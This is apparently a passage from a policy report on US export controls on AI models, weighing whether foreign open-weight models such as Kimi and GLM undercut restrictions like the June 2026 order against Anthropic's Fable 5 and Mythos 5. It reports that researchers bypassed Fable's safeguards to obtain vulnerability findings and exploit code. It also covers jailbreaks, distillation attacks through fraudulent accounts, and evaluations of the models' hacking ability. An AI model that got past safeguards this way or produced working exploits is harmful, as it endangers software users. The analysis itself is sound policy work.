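The automatic exemption avoided most of what had slowed the EAA procedure. Under 4E091, Commerce and Defense would have had no finding to dispute. Officials also would not have had to reveal what they knew about a foreign model's hidden weaknesses. Clinton had exempted encryption from the EAA procedure partly to avoid similar disclosures.

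This speed came from measuring quality by the number of training operations, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same computation. Suppose the Chinese company in the example had matched the larger American model with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Foreign buyers could have downloaded an equivalent of the best American model, yet both American models would have remained subject to export controls. Under the EAA's test, the American company could at least have submitted a comparison of the models' performance.

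The measure could also err in the other direction. The most advanced open-weight model overall might be poor at, say, finding flaws in software. Its publication would still lift controls on a smaller closed model that was exceptionally good at this, and the Secretary would have no chance to object that the two were not comparable in the ability that worried him.

Developers would also have needed to know how many operations had gone into someone else's model, which a foreign company might not disclose. ArentFox Schiff said developers could classify their own models using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or could ask BIS for a classification. A mistake that violated ECRA could bring a civil fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

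Under the text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), American controls also applied to 4E091 weights produced abroad in facilities that used certain controlled American chips, whatever their destination. A foreign company that trained a large closed model on such chips might therefore have needed an American license to export it. That would have made closed foreign models a less dependable substitute for American ones, but the company could have avoided the control by publishing the weights.

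On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule was still legally in effect a year later because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). BIS has since formally repealed it, according to an investment newsletter, Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The repeal appears to be part of a rule on advanced chips that took effect on November 19, 2026, and it presumably removed both 4E091 and the exemption tied to open-weight models.

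## How have DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi been cited against restricting American models?

Opponents of American AI controls have cited Chinese models in two main disputes. In early 2025 they pointed to DeepSeek's R1, mostly to argue against chip controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models, and critics replied that a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could already do what had alarmed officials. They also raised a separate objection, that the order would push foreign customers toward models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

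### The reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, within days of the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. R1 competed with leading American models, and anyone could download it. But its release did not exempt any American model from the rule, because DeepSeek had trained R1 with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Much of the reaction concerned chips. Since 2022 the United States had restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI training chips. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, argued in *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership* that these controls had fallen short because DeepSeek had built a competitive model without the restricted chips. This was only partly right, because DeepSeek's success owed something to a gap in the controls. It reported training R1's base model on the H800, which the American company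 Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits and which Washington did not restrict until October 2023.

The American Action Forum argued that DeepSeek had managed with worse chips. This differs from a foreign availability argument under the EAA, which would have depended on whether a Chinese company could buy chips as good as Nvidia's best from a supplier outside US control. The Forum did not claim that it could. Managing with worse chips could also make a control futile, but the reason would be that the controlled item matters less than officials thought.

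Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the opposite lesson that month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls every year and that DeepSeek's savings were roughly in line with that trend. He wrote that companies use such savings to train better models, not to buy fewer chips. He concluded that a country with far more chips would still pull ahead, and that chip controls were more important than before. Amodei ran a competitor of DeepSeek, but his argument depended on good chips remaining scarce in China, not on R1 being a poor model.

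R1 bears more directly on controls over weights, because a foreign buyer who can't get a closed American model can download R1 instead. Senator Josh Hawley responded with a bill to ban both the export of AI models to China and the import of Chinese ones, including open-weight models, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. An import ban might keep American companies from using R1, but it could not stop a foreign army from using it, so it does not answer the objection that the export ban would not deny that army anything.

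The Just Security article opposed export controls on open American models because developers would have to check who was downloading each model, and foreign buyers could still get copies through theft or intermediaries. Cantwell had made a similar point in 1993 about floppy disks in coat pockets. Both arguments are about American products getting abroad despite controls, so they would apply even if no foreign company made anything comparable.

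The article came closer to the foreign availability argument when it discussed the added risk of releasing one more open model. This risk depends on which comparable models already exist and on who might misuse the new one. An American model could add nothing to the abilities of the Chinese government, which may have powerful closed models of its own, but a great deal to those of a small criminal group, which may rely on whatever it can download. Just Security recommended judging each model's risks separately, with independent oversight, instead of trying to keep public models from particular countries.

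### The order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for defending software against attack.

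Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order followed after the government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a license for any foreign person's access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners in the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

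Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company privately that it needs a license. The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA** allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations** lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

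Commerce had never used the ECRA power before, an export control expert said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Lawyers doubted that either ground supported such a broad order. The regulation concerns a limited set of countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including America's allies. The Harvard Law Review essay noted that the letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user did not receive the technology or source code.

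Commerce could have controlled only the weights, which fit export law better. But *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a control would not have reached ordinary users, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

### What reasons did the government give?

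Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious bypass of Fable's safeguards. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known.

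Some observers suspected another motive. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) said it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic. Evidence about Chinese models is relevant to the reason in Lutnick's letter, because a foreign intelligence service gains little from Fable if it already has an equivalent, but it would be irrelevant if the aim was to punish the company.

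Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. There was no interagency review, and Kessler said the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review license applications, but according to S&P Global (2026), he said "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the same process.

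Kessler's answer fits section 744.22 better than section 4817, whose interagency process must consider foreign development and a control's effectiveness. If Commerce skipped that process, officials could have issued the order without considering whether Chinese models made it pointless.

Lutnick eased the order on June 26. In a second letter, he wrote that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but it did not cover Fable. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again the next day. Access to Mythos remained limited.

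Lutnick's stated reasons for lifting the controls concerned Anthropic's conduct. He said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. In a letter seen by Reuters, he said he had acted after Anthropic agreed to measures such as proactively detecting and addressing security risks, according to DW. Commerce thus decontrolled Fable after Anthropic improved its safeguards and made commitments, whereas it had decontrolled wafer saws in the 1980s because it had found that foreign manufacturers made comparable ones.

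### Could other models do the same?

Anthropic had argued from the first day that the ability shown in the report was "widely available from other models". But the only one it named was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed American model, so the example was evidence of general rather than foreign availability.

If a Chinese intelligence officer could get the same help from GPT-5.5, the order had a gap, but Commerce could try to close it with a letter to OpenAI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that the administration had also restricted OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 by July 1. The administration had no comparable way to withdraw a Chinese model that people had already downloaded.

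Security experts wrote in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director that GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models and Chinese models like Kimi could reproduce the ability that had alarmed the government. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organized the letter. It had more than 40 signatories on the evening of June 14, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

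Anthropic tested this and published the results when Commerce lifted the controls. It found that Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8 could identify the vulnerabilities that Fable had identified for Amazon's researchers. All eight models it listed, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw.

These tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had obtained, and the models can do more. Stamos described Fable's limits and Mythos's greater abilities in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026).

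| Ability | Where a user could get it from Anthropic | Evidence of a foreign equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the flaws in Amazon's report | Fable 5, with the bypass | Kimi K2.7 identified them too |
| Writing code that demonstrates how to exploit one flaw | Fable 5, with the bypass | Kimi K2.7 produced the same demonstration |
| Searching a huge body of code for hours, then writing complete working attacks | Mythos 5, for trusted partners | None in Anthropic's tests |

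If officials were worried about the first two abilities, the experts had a strong case. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome and ran the tests itself, but Kimi's weights are public, so CAISI could have repeated the tests.

The case is much weaker for Mythos, which the order also covered. In the same post that described Kimi's success, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Under Part 768, that statement would probably have defeated a claim that foreign models were comparable in quality to Mythos. Stamos agreed that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, though he considered it less exceptional than people believed. He thought Anthropic had partly created its own problem by promoting Mythos as far ahead of every other model.

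Officials also had some reason to connect Fable with Mythos, because Fable was the same model with more safeguards, and a broad enough bypass might have given its users some of Mythos's abilities. Anthropic said no one had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expected that someone eventually would. The comparison with Kimi therefore depended on whether officials were judging what Amazon had already extracted from Fable or what an attacker might extract later.

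The experts' letter said the order had taken the best models away from defenders, but if Kimi or GPT-5.5 was just as good, defenders had lost little. Both claims can be true only if they refer to different tasks. Stamos said Fable had looked promising for automating detection and security operations, a broader job than finding the flaws in Amazon's report. But if Fable was better than its rivals at that work, a foreign military might also have found it useful for similar work.

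### Did officials compare the models?

On June 18, four members of Congress, Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other public models that remained unrestricted, including open-weight ones, had the same or a similar ability. They also asked whether Commerce had evaluated all models against the same standard and, if so, what it had found.

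The members' question was broader than the EAA's test because it included American models. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817, and they wanted a response by June 26.

Public accounts of the episode up to mid-July mention no official finding on whether foreign models were comparable. Kessler told the House committee that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models' risks, but such an assessment could conclude that Fable was dangerous without addressing whether Kimi was equally dangerous. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but the strength of those safeguards is also a separate question from whether foreign models were comparable.

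The agreement that ended the dispute did not depend on comparing Fable with other models either. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Kimi K2.7 could do the same work for anyone who downloaded it, blocking Fable from doing it took almost nothing away from attackers. The classifier makes more sense as part of a wide safety margin, which Anthropic wanted so that a minor bypass would not expose the model's dangerous abilities.

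Anthropic then proposed a framework for scoring how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One of the four criteria is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools. If a weaker, widely available model can already do the same thing, the score is low. This resembles the requirement of comparable quality, but the existing tool may be American, the framework is voluntary, and a low score would not oblige the government to lift a control.

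### Did the order deny China anything?

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist writing for CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argued that the order denied China little. He said China had recently announced two or three programs that could find vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. He also argued that at least four other countries could hack as well, or nearly as well, as the United States, and that the American advantage came from the skill of the people using the tools.

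If the Chinese announcement was accurate, it would supply the missing evidence on Mythos. But Lewis did not cite a test of the programs, and he acknowledged that China's AI was behind America's overall. Russia also could not use a program belonging to the Chinese government unless China shared it. Under the EAA's approach, officials might have found foreign availability for China but not for Russia, although Lutnick's letter concerned both.

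Russia can download Kimi K2.7 as easily as China can, so the evidence that Kimi matched Fable on a narrow task applies to every country the order was meant to exclude. The evidence that anyone matched Mythos applies at most to China.

Stamos made a broader claim about Chinese models on June 16, just after the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that he considered close to Opus 4.8 at programming. He guaranteed that GLM-5.2 could do everything for which the government had restricted Fable. Nobody had yet published tests of the model's security abilities, so this was an expert's prediction, though a reasonable one given how many weaker models had managed the same tasks.

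### Lost customers and lost trust

Critics of the order often combined three claims: that it withheld nothing people couldn't get elsewhere, that it handed the market to foreign rivals, and that it made allies distrust American suppliers. Only the first is about foreign availability, and each can be true without the others.

If the US government barred all foreigners from a model that no other company could match, it would deny foreign armies something valuable. But a hospital in Portugal would also lose access and switch to a weaker Chinese model, so the American company would lose a customer and Portugal would learn not to depend on American AI. If the government instead barred only the Chinese army, which could download an equally good Chinese model, the ban would deny the army nothing, but the hospital would keep its American model and have little reason to worry about losing it.

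William Reinsch, who defended the encryption controls as a Commerce official in the 1990s, listed encryption in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the think tank CSIS, among earlier cases in which strict controls led buyers to switch to alternatives and other countries to develop them. He said the alternatives might be inferior to the American product but were better than nothing. A product can therefore take American sales without being of comparable quality, as Reinsch had told the Senate about foreign encryption in 1996.

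Reinsch criticized advocates of unlimited exports for ignoring how much American technology would reach China and Russia, and he thought such leaks did more harm now that the United States had an able competitor. His column illustrates why evidence of lost sales cannot settle whether a control works, because a government might accept the losses if the control denied an enemy something important enough.

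The evidence of lost sales from the June order is thin. Graylin and Rosenwasser described the release of GLM-5.2 as the market's reply and dated it to June 13, the day after the order, while Stamos spoke of the model as new on June 16. Whichever date is right, Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, though it could still use Anthropic's shutdown to promote it. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) also described the shutdown as an opening for Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu.

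Graylin and Rosenwasser also cited OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. This is good evidence that customers accept Chinese models. But most of the growth presumably came before June 2026, so the order can't have caused it. The figures also leave out customers who deal directly with Anthropic or OpenAI, and they measure text processed instead of money spent.

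In 2025, the American Action Forum had predicted a similar loss of business. It warned that the diffusion rule would burden exports to about 150 countries, including Portugal, and that customers there might turn to China. Commerce never enforced the rule, so the prediction was never tested.

The arguments that cite Qwen have more to do with trust. Graylin and Rosenwasser pointed out that Singapore's national model and a model from the United Arab Emirates both build on Qwen. Rio de Janeiro's city government published another Qwen-based model two days after the order. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. These projects suggest that some buyers value a model they can keep running without the US government's permission, though they do not show that the model equals the best American one.

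Stamos expected companies to keep an open-weight model as a backup. Fable had been on the market for only a few days, so few companies had built important systems around it. If the government had made Anthropic withdraw Opus 4.8, he said, systems would have failed around the world, because most companies had not prepared to switch models automatically. Lewis reported that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers, and another CEPA article described European anger at the order. These accounts come from the first weeks after the order, before many customers had time to move much business.

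Officials could reduce this distrust and still keep the control by publishing a standard for restricting models, warning customers before a shutdown and exempting buyers in allied countries. None of these changes would require a finding that foreign models were comparable. They would not help if the problem is that an enemy can download an equivalent model. Officials would then have to persuade the foreign developer's government to restrict its future models, or accept that the control no longer keeps the enemy from getting the capability.

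## How close are foreign open-weight models to the American frontier?

In early December 2026, the best foreign open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available American models. The gap was wider in hacking, the ability that prompted the June order against Anthropic, where the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October. Part 768 compares a foreign product with a particular American item, so a foreign availability claim's chances would depend on which American model the government had restricted and what officials feared people would do with it.

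### General ability

Researchers usually describe the gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day when a closed model that scored at least as high was publicly available.

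The Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. This lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so two sound estimates made a month apart can differ by a month. It had reached 93 days by December 3, when the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

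The evidence on whether the gap is shrinking is mixed. By Raschka's measure, the lag at release fell from 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 to 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 days for K3.1 Pro. Edwards and Emberson (2026) of the research group Epoch AI found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the average lag had risen slightly, from three months in an October 2025 analysis to four months since January 2026. But they published in May, before either Kimi model came out.

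The size of the gap also depends on the test. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index when it launched on October 23, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. By that index alone, the Chinese model was nearly as good as the best American one.

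Some of that closeness may come from tuning models to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that such indexes draw on. Many benchmarks are public, so a developer can train a model on similar questions or even on the questions themselves. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight whose questions are secret. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the secret ones. Developers of closed models can tune them too, so tuning explains this difference only if developers of open models do more of it or gain more from it. The secret benchmarks may also happen to test skills at which open models are weaker.

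Epoch AI also gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as building data tools and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like programming and data analysis, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. The test was small, and K3.1 Pro had barely launched when they reported the results. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that models with similar index scores are equally useful at work.

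All these estimates leave out models that American companies have not released. Raschka pointed out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This omission doesn't matter if the government restricts a model already on sale, like Fable 5 in June. If it restricts an unreleased one, the relevant lag is longer, and outsiders cannot measure it.

### Hacking

Epoch AI's six-to-seven-month figure comes from a version of its general index that focuses on cybersecurity. Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart cautioned that some scores came from only a few tests.

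Epoch AI measured the lag back from October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, according to the consultancy noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Measured from the announcement, the lag was four to five months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a similar lag for earlier models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

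GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on longer tasks. On 70 tests of narrow skills, it was closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In a simulated attack that required many steps in sequence, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

A lag of a few months can also hide a large difference in ability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, which was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure. They gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and asked it to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack. Kimi K3 wrote none of the most serious kind, which let the attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models wrote them for 20 of the flaws on average, according to the *UK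 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven of theirs. The simulated network had no active defenders, so completing the attack doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

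Two weeks earlier, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to GPT-5.2, released about six months before it, and comparable in hacking to Opus 4.6. AISI also matched its hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which makes the result more credible. GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than in overall ability, so dangerous skills do not always take longer to spread.

In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That is twice the average lag that Edwards and Emberson reported the same month, but they used different tests and averaged over the best open models since January, while CAISI assessed only one. CAISI also found DeepSeek's model cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini,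 a small American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI's two evaluations from 2025 were less precise about the gap. In November, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. CAISI had earlier found that several DeepSeek models trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which would rule on a foreign availability claim, so its evaluations are the closest thing to an official view on whether foreign models are of comparable quality. They would have given the Commerce Secretary good grounds to reject a claim that Kimi K3 matched the best American models at hacking.

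That conclusion may not hold for long. In June, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that powerful hacking abilities could no longer be kept from malicious users, because open-weight models had closed the gap. The July tests showed that he was too early, at least for the most serious exploits. But in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

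GLM-5.3 started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A fix shows where the flaw is, so an attacker who works quickly can exploit the flaw before users update. Working from a fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and it doesn't make GLM-5.3 equal to the best closed models. But export controls could no longer keep this ability from anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware.

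The best open-weight model overall is not necessarily the best at hacking. Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Its three-month lag in general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it can attack software. But anyone with the weights can train the model further and may be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed.

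### Safeguards and the right comparison

AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests to measure the most each model could do. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants help writing an exploit. A less skilled Chinese model that always tries may be more useful to it than an American model that could write the exploit but usually refuses. If Commerce restricts the public version of the American model, the fair comparison is with that version, safeguards included. If it restricts the weights, officials should compare the models without safeguards, since a foreign buyer who held the weights could probably remove the safeguards.

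The same issue arises in biology, where there is much less public evidence. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or biology with both peaceful and harmful uses.

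### Can foreign buyers get the models?

Open-weight models easily meet Part 768's requirement of availability in fact once they are online.

A company may release a model with only a promise to publish its weights later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The wait for K3.1 Pro's weights was 12 days. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, though Epoch AI was counting it as an open-weight model by mid-October. Until the weights are published, the developer can still turn foreign customers away.

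Licenses can restrict some users even after a model's weights are released. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the standard MIT license, which allows almost any use, noze reported. Moonshot's own license for Kimi K3 lets other companies run the model on their own computers, according to TechInformed. A custom license can set extra conditions for particular users, such as large businesses that sell access to the model. Such a condition might raise the price for a hospital that buys access from a hosting company. It would hardly stop a foreign army from running its own copy, because Moonshot would struggle to detect this or enforce the license.

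Wide use of a foreign model is good evidence that buyers can get it and that it works, though a claimant would not need to prove wide use. A claimant could support the case with OpenRouter's figures, which show heavy use of Chinese open-weight models, and with CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the global use of Chinese models.

These figures are weaker evidence of comparable quality, because customers often choose a model that is cheap and good enough. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that open models would spread mainly in repetitive automation, such as routine business processes. A company can use a Chinese model to process all its invoices and still need an American one for its hardest programming.

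### Are there enough copies, and computers to run them?

The weights can be copied any number of times, but running a large model requires expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). A computer has to keep all of them in fast memory to run the model at a useful speed.

1. If each parameter takes one byte, the weights fill 2,800 gigabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each, usually at a small cost in quality, reduces this to 1,400 gigabytes.
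2. Suppose an AI chip has 192 gigabytes of memory. Eight chips have 1,536 gigabytes, enough for one compressed copy with 136 gigabytes left over for the text the model is working on.
3. Without the compression, the weights alone need 15 chips.
4. A good graphics card for a home computer might have 32 gigabytes, so the compressed copy would need 44 of them.

NVIDIA lists its Blackwell chips, a recent and powerful generation, as the supported hardware for its version of Kimi K3. An army could easily afford an eight-chip Blackwell server, but most individuals could not.

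Smaller models need less memory. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), so a compressed copy takes 372 gigabytes and fits on three of the same chips. The model uses only about 40 billion parameters for each piece of text it produces, which saves a lot of computation, but all of them must stay in memory because the next piece may need a different 40 billion.

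The lag behind the best American models depends on the user's hardware. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI lists its 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. A government with a data center might be three months behind, while someone with a gaming computer is up to a year behind.

For a controlled country, BIS would measure the foreign supply against military needs. An army would need about 8,000 of the chips in the example to run 1,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once. That is a large number, but China could presumably spare enough chips, since it has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The United States received 72 percent, so China would be at a much greater disadvantage if the army wanted to run millions of copies.

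Some military uses need very little computing. At $1,000 per Firefox attack, $1 million would pay for about 1,000 similar attacks, if enough suitable flaws existed. Officials could not easily argue that a chip shortage would stop a foreign intelligence service from doing this.

Hardware matters more when the control covers access to a closed model, as the June order did. Anthropic's customers use its computers as well as its model. Someone who switches to downloaded weights has to buy computers or pay a hosting company. A country with few chips and no access to foreign hosts would therefore be worse off even if the Chinese model were just as good.

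### Which controls would fail the test now?

The test would be easiest to meet for older American models. The table applies the quality criterion to several possible controls, assuming the buyer can get enough computing power.

| What the control would deny | Is a foreign open-weight model comparable? |
|---|---|
| General ability at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched its level on Raschka's index |
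| General ability at the level of Claude Fable 5.2 | No. It scored 368 to Kimi's 337 |
| Hacking at the level of GPT-5.4 | Probably. GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index |
| Hacking at the level of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra | No. Both scored 171 to GLM-5.3's 160 |
| The best reasoning about images | Probably not. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch AI's furniture assembly test in September |
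| Help with dangerous biology | Unclear, because there are few public tests |
| The abilities of unreleased American models | Nobody outside the companies can tell |

The evidence supports nothing stronger than "probably," because two models can have the same average score but very different strengths, and the criteria in Part 768 include more than performance.

The answers also change quickly. Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's score on Raschka's index, so Fable 5, which Commerce restricted in June, must have scored lower. A foreign open-weight model had therefore overtaken Fable 5 in general ability by November 4, less than five months after the order. If Commerce had kept the order, a foreign availability claim that was weak in June might have been strong by November.

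Part 768 might have been too slow to help Anthropic much. Even if BIS had opened an assessment in June and published its finding within the five-month limit, Anthropic could have waited until November. By then it had a better model to sell. If Commerce had restricted that model too, Anthropic would have needed a new claim, and no foreign open-weight model yet matched the newer model.

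## Are the foreign models an independent and lasting source?

Chinese open-weight models meet Part 768's requirement of a non-US source because their developers are outside US jurisdiction. But American officials allege that the developers relied on American models and chips to train them. If so, the US government could slow the development of later models by cutting off access to those models and chips. The Chinese government could also stop Chinese companies from publishing new weights, though neither government could recall the weights already in circulation.

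A product can draw heavily on American technology and still count as foreign, as the many foreign encryption products built on the American DES did. But BIS asks where a product's components come from, presumably because Washington can sometimes stop a foreign product by withholding its American parts. A foreign night-vision camera, for example, might need an American sensor, and its maker could not build more cameras without it. A chip used to train an AI model is more like a machine tool in the camera factory. Without the chip, the developer may struggle to make its next model, but the finished one still works.

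### What is distillation?

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones.

Suppose a company wants its model to repair faulty software. It could let the model attempt each repair hundreds of times and reward the attempts that work, which takes a lot of computing power. Or it could collect good repairs from a better model and train its own model to imitate them. These repairs are most useful if they include the better model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the method as well as the result.

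Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

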